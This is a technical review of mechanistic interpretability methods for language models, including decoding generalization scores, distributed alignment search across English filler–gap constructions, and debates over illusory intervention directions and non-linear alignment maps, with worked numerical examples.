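The timing of the measurements makes this less surprising. The analyses used all the correct trials, most of which come well after a switch. A block lasts about 23 lines, and all four words have appeared under the new rule after about eight lines on average. A model that relearns each word separately could therefore form a general code for the rule late in the block, too late to help with inference. Measuring CCGP only on the first few lines after each switch would test this, but would need many more sessions.

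Information may also leak from training to testing. The test words are new to the decoder, but they come from the same blocks as the training words, and neighbouring lines share nearly all of their prompt. The decoder could therefore learn to recognise individual blocks instead of the rule they have in common. Zeng and Wang describe no test on whole blocks left out of training. Another check would be to train a decoder on control labels that arbitrarily assign half of each rule's blocks to each class, and see whether it also transfers between words.

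### Model size as a confound

Larger models showed inference more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the share of sessions with inference and the logarithm of model size. Zeng and Wang pooled the sessions from all 11 models, so the sessions with inference come disproportionately from larger models, which may have a higher CCGP for reasons unrelated to inference.

An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that CCGP is always 0.70 in small models and always 0.90 in large ones, whether or not a session shows inference. Small models show inference in 3% of sessions and large ones in 30%, and each group has the same number of sessions. The average CCGP is then 0.88 in sessions with inference and 0.78 in the rest. This gap of 0.10 is as large as the one Zeng and Wang found, even though CCGP has no relation to inference within any model.

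It is unclear whether this happened. Ordinary decoding of the rule improved significantly with model size. CCGP in the eight-condition analysis also tended to rise with size (a correlation of 0.49), but the trend was not significant with only 11 models. Zeng and Wang tested the gap by shuffling the "inference" labels across all sessions, which does not control for model size. Shuffling the labels only among sessions of the same model would control for it.

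Zeng and Wang also found that the geometry was weaker on error trials within the sessions that showed inference. That comparison is less vulnerable to differences between models, but it can be distorted by the first trial after a switch, which is almost always an error because the model has not yet seen evidence of the new rule. The model should still be representing the old rule on that trial, so a decoder scored against the new one will do badly. Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the first five trials after each switch, but Zeng and Wang do not describe a similar exclusion.

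### Training the behaviour and training the geometry

Zeng and Wang also trained the models in two ways and compared each one with its original version, which removes the confound with size.

| | Original models | Trained on task transcripts | Trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16% | 76% | 43% |
| Accuracy on the first inference trial | 45% | 77% | 63% |

The first method trained the models to predict responses and outcomes in transcripts of the task. The transcripts used different nonsense words from the final test, so the models could not succeed by memorising them. CCGP rose from 0.59 to 0.67 and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training objective had no term for geometry. This shows that learning the task changes the geometry, but the change could be a by-product of learning.

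The second method, GeoStruct, works in the opposite direction. It drops the usual text-prediction objective and trains only on the angles between coding directions. For example, the difference between the two rules should point the same way for every combination of response and outcome, and the differences between responses and between outcomes should be similarly consistent. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%, which is the study's best evidence that geometry affects behaviour.

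However, GeoStruct also gives the model information about the answers. It groups the activations by the true rule, the correct response and the outcome, at a point where the model has read the word but not yet responded. The original model presumably already distinguishes the two responses internally, and grouping the activations by the correct response could strengthen that distinction, even though the objective does not directly train the model to write "left" or "right". The improvement might therefore come from learning which responses are correct, with the parallel directions as a side effect.

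Zeng and Wang report no control with shuffled labels. Such a control would show how much improvement any training of this kind produces. Training on the rule differences alone, without the correct responses, would be even more informative, as would making the directions parallel for one of the meaningless splits of the eight conditions.

The study includes a partial control, in which the researchers applied GeoStruct to different layers using the same labels and transcripts. Applying it only to the lower layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by 5 percentage points, which was not significant. Applying it to the middle or higher layers raised accuracy by 17 and 21 points, respectively. Exposure to the labels and transcripts alone therefore can't explain the larger gains. But the higher layers are also closer to the output, where information about the correct response would be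 most useful.

Results from the two methods suggest that geometry is at most part of the explanation. Applying GeoStruct to the higher layers raised their parallelism score to about 0.87, while transcript training produced a score of 0.64 across all layers. Yet GeoStruct led to less inference than transcript training did. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of layers.

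### What CCGP can support

Of the three claims, CCGP tests shared readout. A high score is a stronger result than a single successful transfer because it averages over many ways of leaving conditions out. But the bent square has a CCGP of 91% even though its coding directions are 53 degrees apart, so a high score does not establish shared geometry.

The parallelism score measures shared geometry more directly. By that measure, the language models' codes for the rule are only partly shared between words, even in sessions with inference.

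Neither measure tests whether the model uses the same code for the rule across words. In the sessions without inference, decoders could transfer the rule between words while the model apparently did not. GeoStruct comes closer to such a test because it changes the geometry and measures the effect on behaviour, but it also changes the model's weights, which may alter much else. A more direct experiment would leave the weights unchanged. Researchers could find the direction for the rule using two of the words, then replace the activation along that direction with its value under the other rule while the model reads a third word. If the model then switched its response from left to right, the later layers would be using the same code for the rule with the third word as with the first two.

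## One causal alignment tested across English sentence constructions

In experiments on English syntax, researchers learn a direction from one type of sentence, swap the activation's value along that direction in another type, and measure how the model's next-word prediction changes. The weights stay fixed, so any change in the prediction comes from the swap.

### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although an English object normally follows its verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Changing one word removes both:

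- I know **who** the man liked → "."
- I know **that** the man liked → "him"

Two sentences that differ only in this way are a minimal pair. The sentence with "who" can end at "liked", but in the one with "that", the verb still needs an object. A model has to carry information about the filler across several words to predict the next word in both.

Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and topicalization, which moves a phrase to the front ("Actually, the boy the man liked"), also have a filler and a gap. Many linguists think these constructions share a mechanism. In all of them, the filler can be several clauses away from its gap, and certain structures called islands tend to block the connection. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) give the example "I know what she hates art and loves" in *Causal Drawbridges*, which sounds wrong even though its meaning is clear. The relative clause in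 "the music that she hates art and loves" sounds wrong too. But each construction has its own quirks, so a model could plausibly learn a separate rule for each.

### Swapping one direction

An interchange intervention tests whether a particular part of a network stores a particular variable. For the minimal pair above, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the source sentence, "I know who the man liked", and save the activation at one word and layer.
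2. Run the model on the base sentence, "I know that the man liked", but replace part of its activation at the same place with the saved values.
3. Let the later layers finish, and see whether the model now predicts "." instead of "him".

If the replaced part stores whether a filler is present, the prediction should change. But it is hard to choose the right part to replace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input from the source should make the output true, but copying the first hidden unit gives a score of −0.26, which still means "false". If we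 undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the score is 0.08, which means "true". The network therefore stores the first input separately from the second, along a direction that combines the two hidden units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by gradient descent. It starts from an arbitrary direction, makes swaps on many training pairs, and adjusts the direction until the swaps produce the intended predictions. The studies of filler–gap sentences use a single direction **a**, of length 1. If **b** is the base activation and **s** the source activation, the new activation is

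**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

Suppose **a** = (0.6, 0.8), the base is **b** = (1, 2) and the source is **s** = (6, 2). The base has a value of 2.2 along **a** and the source has 5.2. The swap adds the difference, 3, along **a**, which gives (2.8, 4.4). This point has the source's value along **a** and the base's value at right angles to it.

A perfect result doesn't show what the swapped part represents. In a second task, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a part of the activations that passed every swap test for this relation, but that part contained the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

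### Seven constructions in one model

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied DAS to Pythia, a family of open language models. The main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models gave similar ones.

| Construction | With a filler → next word | Without a filler → next word |
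|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked → "." | I know that the man liked → "him" |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked → "." | I wonder if the man liked → "him" |
| Main question | Who did the man like → "?" | Did the man like → "him" |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → "was" | The boy and the man liked → "him" |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → "." | It was clear that the man liked → "the boy" |
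| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → "was" | That the man liked → "it" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → "." | Actually, the man liked → "the boy" |

The researchers learned a separate direction for every layer at each of four positions: the filler, "the", the noun and the verb. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on six of the seven, leaving one out. Each training set had 200 sentences and their partners. They also varied animacy by making versions about things instead of people, with "what" for "who", "it" for "him" and verbs such as "built".

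Boguraev and colleagues describe an evaluation in which both sentences in a test pair come from the construction under test, and only the direction comes from elsewhere. An offset between constructions therefore can't distort the result the way it can for a probe with a fixed threshold.

Their measure, the odds score, comes from *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for methods of this kind. It is the change in the log of the ratio between the two next words' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "him" a probability of 20% and "." 1% before the swap, and the reverse afterwards. The ratio changes by a factor of 400, so the score is ln 400, or about 6.

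The table gives the average scores implied by the regression of Boguraev and colleagues, using the best layer at each position.

| Position | Construction in training, same animacy | Construction left out, same animacy | Construction in training, other animacy | Construction left out, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| "the" | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
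| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Leaving a construction out of training lowered the score by only 6% at the verb, but by about half at the filler. Scores for filler–gap sentences were significantly higher than those for two control tasks at every position. Each layer has its own direction, and the best layer can differ between conditions, so the two scores behind the 6% figure may not be directly comparable.

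Animacy matters more than construction at three of the four positions. At the verb, a direction tested on a familiar construction but with the other animacy scores 7.09, compared with 10.83 for an unfamiliar construction with the same animacy. The directions therefore encode more than the presence of a filler. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect of animacy to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if it contains a word they have just encountered.

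Boguraev and colleagues also tested directions learned from one-clause sentences on two-clause ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", failed around "said", and worked again by "liked". They conclude that the model handles main and embedded clauses differently. A simpler possibility is that a direction learned at "liked", just before a gap, has little effect at "said" because no gap follows it.

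### Sources and sinks

Boguraev and colleagues treated the constructions as a network, weighting the arrow from one construction to another by how well a direction from the first worked on the second. Constructions that transfer well to others are "sources", and those that receive transfer well are "sinks". In 16,622 English sentences from the web, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 main questions, 20 clefts, and 6 each of pseudo-clefts and topicalizations. Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks, and common ones were slightly stronger sources. They suggest that a model learns robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuses them for rare ones.

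Seven constructions are weak evidence for a trend in which common constructions are sources and rare ones are sinks, and there are two large exceptions. Relative clauses are the most common construction but a weak source, and topicalization is rare but a weak sink. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others, and their regression does find more transfer between constructions with similar features.

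How they scale the scores could also create sources and sinks. They divide each transfer score by the direction's score on its own construction, not by the best score on the construction under test. Suppose A's direction scores 8 on construction A and B's direction scores 16 on construction B. If each direction scores half as high on the other construction as that construction's own direction does, A's direction scores 8 on B and B's scores 4 on A. Scaling turns these into 1.0 (8/8) and 0.25 (4/16), so B looks like a strong sink and a weak source, although transfer is equally good both ways.

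### A model trained on as much text as a child hears

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the method to a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as an English-speaking child hears by age 12. They compared main questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is very rare in speech to children.

| Trained on → tested on | Score after 100 million tokens | Share of the test construction's own score |
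|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 10.56 | |
| Topicalization → questions | 7.82 | 74% |
| Topicalization → topicalization | 9.79 | |
| Questions → topicalization | 6.21 | 63% |

Transfer was better from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted from frequency. Unlike the sources and sinks above, this asymmetry remains after dividing by the score of the construction under test, so a difference in signal strength alone probably doesn't explain it. The asymmetry disappeared when the model trained for longer.

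The scores rose from about 0.8 after one million tokens to 3 after ten million, and passed 8 at around 50 million. Children are sensitive to fillers and gaps by about 18 months, long before they have heard that much language. Desai and Nair conclude that children need some built-in bias towards linguistic structure. Transfer between constructions never matched performance within a construction, and the average difference was 1.33. This finding is more relevant to the question of a shared code.

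### The same test between languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, published by Boguraev, Mahowald and two colleagues in August 2026, extended the method to 15 languages and four models. Its filler–gap experiment covered English, French, German, Dutch, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. In all 12 combinations of model and position, directions learned in one language worked significantly better in the other languages than on the controls.

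Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. At the verb, the score was about 1.04 lower for each standard deviation of grammatical distance. But similar languages also have more related words and share more tokens, and the researchers did not have enough data to separate these influences.

The link with frequency did not clearly hold for languages. In the one model with public training data, the amount of text in a language correlated at 0.36 with its strength as a source and at −0.06 with its strength as a sink. Languages that were good sources also tended to be good sinks (0.44), and the researchers call these languages "hubs". All these correlations are imprecise because there were only seven languages.

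### What a successful swap adds to a successful probe

A probe that transfers between two contexts shows that information lies along the same direction in both, and a swap that transfers also shows that the model's later layers respond to that direction in both contexts.

A rough calculation makes the difference clear. In the construction under test, let **δ** be the difference between the source and base activations. Let **g** be the gradient of the log odds of the gap's next word, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. If the response is roughly linear, then

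effect of the swap ≈ (**δ**·**a**) × (**g**·**a**)

The first factor is what a probe detects: whether the two sentences differ along **a**. The second is whether a change along **a** affects the output. The swap has no effect if either is zero. (The two factors can come from different parts of **a**, so success doesn't prove that the model normally stores the variable along that direction.)

Swaps are also more sensitive to angles than probes are. If **δ** and **g** are parallel and **a** is at an angle θ to both, the effect of a swap is cos² θ times its maximum. At 60 degrees, only a quarter of the effect remains, whereas the probe in the first worked example still classified 93% of cases correctly. By this crude measure, Boguraev and colleagues' scores for left-out constructions correspond to angles of about 15 degrees at the verb and 45 degrees at the filler, which suggests that the direction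 is largely shared at the verb and partly shared at the filler.

### Does the direction just push the next word?

The near-perfect transfer at the verb may have a much simpler cause. A model's last layer turns each activation into a score for every possible next word, so some direction always raises the score of "." and lowers that of "him", whatever the sentence is about. DAS could find that direction at "liked", and it would transfer to any construction with the same two next words, even if the model recognised gaps in a completely different way in each construction.

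Many of the constructions do have the same next words. Four of the seven continue with "." after the gap, and four continue with "him" when there is no gap. The effect of animacy fits this explanation too, since changing from people to things replaces "him" with "it" in most constructions.

At the verb, the only grammatical similarity that significantly improved transfer was being inside the same type of phrase. But the three constructions inside a verb phrase also all continue with "." after the gap, so the shared next word may explain some of the improvement. If we treat the three constructions that aren't inside a larger phrase as matching one another, half of the matching pairs have the same next word after the gap, compared with about a quarter of the other pairs.

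The explanation is weaker at earlier words. "The" usually comes after "who", so a direction that immediately made "." more likely would be no use there. The information has to reach the verb first. But at the filler, the direction might just detect the word "who", which five of the seven constructions use. Transfer to a left-out construction with the other animacy, where "what" or "which" replaces "who", is only 0.54.

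The best evidence therefore comes from "the", where the model has already processed the filler but is not yet predicting the word after the gap. The score there is 1.83 even with a new construction and the other animacy, so the swap changes the ratio of probabilities about sixfold. Transfer into pseudo-clefts was especially strong at this position. A push towards "." can't explain this, because a pseudo-cleft continues with "was" after its gap. Only relative clauses also continue with "was", and they are a weak source.

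Boguraev and Mahowald provide related evidence from syntactic islands. They learned directions from ordinary embedded questions and tested them on 33 phrases with "and". Some of these phrases allow a gap, as in "I know what she looked down and saw", and others resist one. The swap had a larger effect in phrases where the model assigned a gap a higher probability, even when they made the swap at the filler, "what". A model that processes text from left to right has the same activation at "what" whichever phrase follows, so the difference in effect comes from how it processes the later words. If the swap only pushed the model towards "." by a fixed amount, its effect would not depend on those words in this way.

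**Controls.** Most of the controls in these studies can't test the shared-output explanation, because their next words are different.

| Control | Next words | Would a push from "him" to "." transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs with and without an object (2025) | . / him | Yes |
| Subject–verb agreement (2025) | is / are | No |
| Unrelated words (multilingual) | dog / give | No |
| Other grammatical phenomena (multilingual) | is / are, he / she | No |

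Only the control in the first row can test whether the shared output explains the transfer. It uses pairs such as "Once some man ran", which can end there, and "Today that boy liked", which needs an object. Neither has a filler. If the direction at the verb only shifted the output from "him" toward ".", it should work as well on these pairs as on questions, but it worked significantly less well. The shared output therefore can't explain all of the transfer, though it may explain part of it. This control is uninformative at earlier words, because nothing before the verb signals which ending to expect.

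Desai and Nair's constructions continue with "?" and ".", so their transfer of 63% to 74% can't come from making one particular word more likely. It could come from making punctuation in general more likely, and they mention punctuation as a possible confound.

The multilingual study tested its directions on new next words, such as "," and "a" instead of "." and "the". For subject–verb agreement, transfer with the new words beat the unrelated-word control in all 12 tests. For filler–gap sentences, it did so in only 4 of 12, three of them at the verb. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the smaller number of languages and a scaling step that shrinks the scores. But the same languages gave significant results in all 12 tests with the original words, so sample size isn't the whole explanation. And if the scaling divides the transfer and control scores by the same number, it shrinks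 the difference and its uncertainty equally, which wouldn't affect significance. Some of the original transfer probably depended on the particular next words. Punctuation also remains a possible explanation, since a comma replaces the full stop in five of the seven languages.

German and Dutch could help here because their verbs come last. In German, "Ich weiß, was sie" continues with the verb "sah" (saw), not with punctuation. The existing data contain 20 ordered pairs between these two languages and the other five, so the researchers could report transfer for those pairs separately.

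In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) used the same seven constructions with more varied words. They learned each DAS direction from six constructions and tested it on two sets of sentences from the seventh. The first set drew on the same vocabulary as the training sentences, while the second had an entirely different vocabulary and a new template. The directions generalized poorly to the second set. Since vocabulary and template changed together, it's unclear which caused the poor generalization.

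They also swapped the whole output of individual attention heads, which requires no training and so can't overfit. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same three heads had large effects across the filler–gap constructions. Kumon and Yanaka compared this with words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negative ("No student liked any"). For these words, the important components differed between constructions, even though the next words in the examples were always "any" and "some". Evidently, constructions can share the same output words without relying on the same heads.

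But constructions could share heads without sharing a code, because one head could carry different information in each. Strengthening the three heads also improved the model's performance on several grammatical phenomena that don't involve fillers, so their role may be quite general.

A test using verbs that need a preposition before an object, such as "smiled", could distinguish between the explanations. "I know that the man smiled" can end there, but "I know who the man smiled" has to continue with a word such as "at". A filler such as "who" therefore makes a full stop less likely after "smiled" but more likely after "liked".

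A researcher could learn a direction from topicalization or clefts and make the swap at "man", before the model has read either verb. If the direction encodes a filler that still needs a gap, the same swap should make "." more likely after "liked" and less likely after "smiled". A direction that only favours "." or punctuation in general should make "." more likely after both verbs. None of these studies reports such a test.

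## When a successful intervention does not identify the model's own variable

If swapping part of an activation changes a model's prediction as expected, the later layers must respond to the part that changed. But the model might never use that part this way without the intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a learned direction can combine a part that tracks the variable but doesn't affect the output with an unrelated part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping along such a direction can also work in a second context, so a swap that works in both contexts doesn't necessarily show that the model itself uses the direction in both.

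### One direction with two unrelated parts

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The first, h₁, is −1 for an unfavourable review and 1 for a favourable one, but it doesn't affect the later layers. The second, h₂, does affect them, but it is 0 for every review. This layer therefore has no influence on whether the model treats a review as favourable.

A researcher takes an unfavourable review as the base, (−1, 0), and a favourable one as the source, (1, 0), and swaps along the direction (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, that direction is (0.71, 0.71). The base has a value of −0.71 along it and the source has 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1), to the base, giving (0, 1). This switches on h₂, and the output changes as it would for a favourable review.

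Swapping only h₁ would do nothing because the later layers don't use it, and swapping only h₂ would do nothing because it is 0 in both reviews.

The approximate formula for the effect of a swap, (**δ**·**a**) × (**g**·**a**), shows why training can find such directions. Here **δ** is the difference between the source and base activations, **g** is the output's sensitivity to each direction, and φ is the angle between them. The most effective direction **a** lies halfway between **δ** and **g**, and its effect is

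|**δ**| |**g**| (1 + cos φ) / 2

Swapping the layer's whole activation has an effect of |**δ**| |**g**| cos φ. When φ is 90 degrees, as in the example, this effect is zero, but swapping along the best single direction still has half the effect it would have if **δ** and **g** were parallel. DAS, the method behind the filler–gap results, searches for directions with large effects, so it can easily select one like this.

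Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to learn one direction for the order of the names inside the feed-forward layer of block 8, which the earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

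The feed-forward layer has 3,072 internal activations but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. The researchers repeated the swap without the part of the direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions. (No direction in the residual stream is irrelevant to every later layer, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

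| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

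A reduction above 100% means that the model gives the wrong name a higher score than the right one on average. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on dimensions that the rest of the model can't read, and swapping the whole activation slightly increased the score gap in favor of the right name. By the formula above, the angle between **δ** and **g** would be about 95 degrees in the feed-forward layer and 38 degrees in the residual stream. These estimates are crude because the model's response isn't linear.

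The researchers also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such a direction can evidently exist even when the layer has learned nothing about names.

### The same direction in a second context

Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not in the training data, so the feed-forward direction had already passed a mild transfer test.

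A slightly larger example shows how such a direction could pass a harder test. Suppose h₁ tracks the verdict x in both restaurant and film reviews, and h₂ is always 0. The network also stores the verdict in h₃ for restaurants and in h₄ for films, and separate later computations use h₃ and h₄. The output is 2h₂ + h₃ for restaurants and 2h₂ + h₄ for films. The base review is unfavourable (x = −1) and the source review is favourable (x = 1).

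| | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (x, 0, x, 0) | (x, 0, 0, x) |
| Output without a swap | −1 | −1 |
| Output after swapping h₃ | 1 | −1 |
| Output after swapping along (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The network uses h₃ for restaurants, but swapping h₃ has no effect on films. The misleading direction works perfectly in both contexts. A researcher who picked the direction that transferred better would therefore pick the misleading one and wrongly conclude that the network uses one variable for both kinds of review. The transfer does establish shared readout, since a probe on h₁ would work in both contexts.

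### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may well include some of that variation.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, with activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always 0, h₃ carries the signal. But lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction for h₃, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the base's h₃ with the source's gives an output of 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8. The removal test would therefore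 wrongly classify the h₃ direction as an illusion.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at a length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line it defines, which means scaling it to length 1, and this makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention the scaling but wrongly say that it would make the loss larger. Still, the corrected test doesn't catch the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) either. The toy network has only one output, so the connected part of any direction lies along the same line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs.

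Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider a swap that changes 4.2% of predictions a failure to find any structure, especially since DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream when they repeated the experiment. They add that a large reduction in preference can mean very little. For example, if a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the prediction stays the same.

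That warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2's preference is not that slight. The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and reducing the log of that ratio by 46.7% lowers the ratio to about 6. Several components often contribute to one signal, so one with this much influence would matter if the influence were real.

The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Because each direction only had to work on the pair used to train it, it could just mean "give the source's answer". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, because generalization would be evidence of a more interesting variable. They are right, but the restaurant and film example shows that a misleading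 direction can also generalize.

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same arithmetic. In the two-activation example, let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. Both a and b change from −1 to 1 when the review changes from unfavourable to favourable, and since h₂ = (a − b)/2, their effects on the output cancel. The swap changes a but not b, so the effects no longer cancel. One could therefore say that the layer contains two real variables with opposite effects, instead of one disconnected direction and one silent one. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out in GPT-2, but think it unlikely that every layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. The choice of description hardly matters for the question of shared use, because the layer's net contribution is normally zero either way.

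### Activations outside their normal range

In the first example, the swap produced (0, 1), although h₂ is never 1 on a real review. A researcher could have noticed this by comparing the new activation with natural ones.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, often produce activations outside the natural range. This can happen even when every coordinate comes from a natural activation. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

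Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a pathway that is otherwise silent, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed:

- Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- One unit in the next layer computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and passes on only positive results. On all four natural activations the result is zero or negative, so the unit is silent.

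Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), should turn B into A. It moves (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where the silent unit outputs 0.5. The network outputs "A" entirely because of this unit, which no real example of A activates. Steering along truth directions carries the same risk.

The side effects can also depend on context. In an extended version of the network, the same change gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated class, "C", in others, where the unmodified network would not answer "C". A swap may therefore fail to transfer because of a side effect, even if the network uses the same variable in both contexts.

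*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examined how readily DAS uses hidden pathways that researchers had planted in four language models. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathways. This shows that DAS tends to use a hidden pathway when it is easier than the model's own, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models contain such a pathway.

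Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. They then trained alignments for small networks on one group of classes and tested them on another. Alignments trained with the penalty transferred better, and the distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variance in transfer. This distance is therefore useful to report alongside a transfer score, although the tasks were artificial and a small distance doesn't guarantee that a swap avoids hidden pathways.

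### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

The silent-direction problem arises even though the alignment map in DAS, the function that re-describes a layer's activations before the swap, can only rotate them. The definition of a causal alignment also allows more complicated maps, as long as they are reversible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the method can't distinguish between algorithms. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some map makes every swap between inputs come out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

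- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

One set of activations can fit two algorithms. Suppose, for example, that a network has to output whether two yes-or-no answers are the same, and one layer stores each combination of answers as a number.

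| Answers | Stored number | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | same |
| no, yes | 1 | different |
| yes, no | 2 | different |
| yes, yes | 3 | same |

One map could translate each number into the two answers. If the base is 1 (no, yes) and the source's first answer is "yes", the swap gives (yes, yes), which is 3, and the network correctly outputs "same". Another map could translate each number into the output and the first answer. If the base is 0 (same, no) and the source's output is "different", the swap gives (different, no), which is 1, and the network outputs "different". Both maps pass every test, so the swaps can't show whether this layer stores the answers for a later comparison or has already compared them.

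With real activations, a sufficiently powerful map could work like a lookup table. It would identify the input from its activation, look up the value the algorithm assigns to that input, and, after the swap, choose an activation that produces the required output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a naive definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The paper accepts that with unconstrained maps, every neural network implements every algorithm.

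Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. They tested Pythia language models on the same kind of sentence about two names, with an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. The maps achieved 100% success on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The success rate of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

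In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to solve a logic problem with one particular algorithm, then tested for that algorithm and for a different one that gives the same answers. With rotations, the right algorithm scored perfectly and the wrong one about 75%, or 65% when the researchers reversed the roles. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly. So only rotations could distinguish the algorithms, at least in networks whose training had put the variables in separate activations.

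A map can exist and still be hard to learn. For one algorithm, which only stores part of the input, even the non-linear maps stayed near chance accuracy (50%). They fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but reached no more than 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million.

### Requiring one alignment to work in new contexts

A lookup table has no entries for inputs it has never seen. Fixing the map and testing it in new contexts should therefore rule out pure memorisation, and one of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues supports this. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still worked perfectly and a rotation worked fairly well. (The paper's main text describes the failure as general, but the appendix reports it only for the untrained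 model.)

Even a single direction needs this kind of test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it has more adjustable numbers than the filler–gap experiments had training pairs, so it could fit those pairs by accident.

But generalization doesn't fully restore the constraint. The activations still contain information about the words, so a non-linear map could learn to compute the order of the names itself, as an ordinary classifier might. It would then succeed with new names even if the model had not computed their order at that layer. In the logic experiment, the non-linear maps fitted the wrong algorithm on unseen test inputs, though these resembled the training inputs more closely than a new context would. An intervention that works through a silent direction can also succeed without a complicated map.

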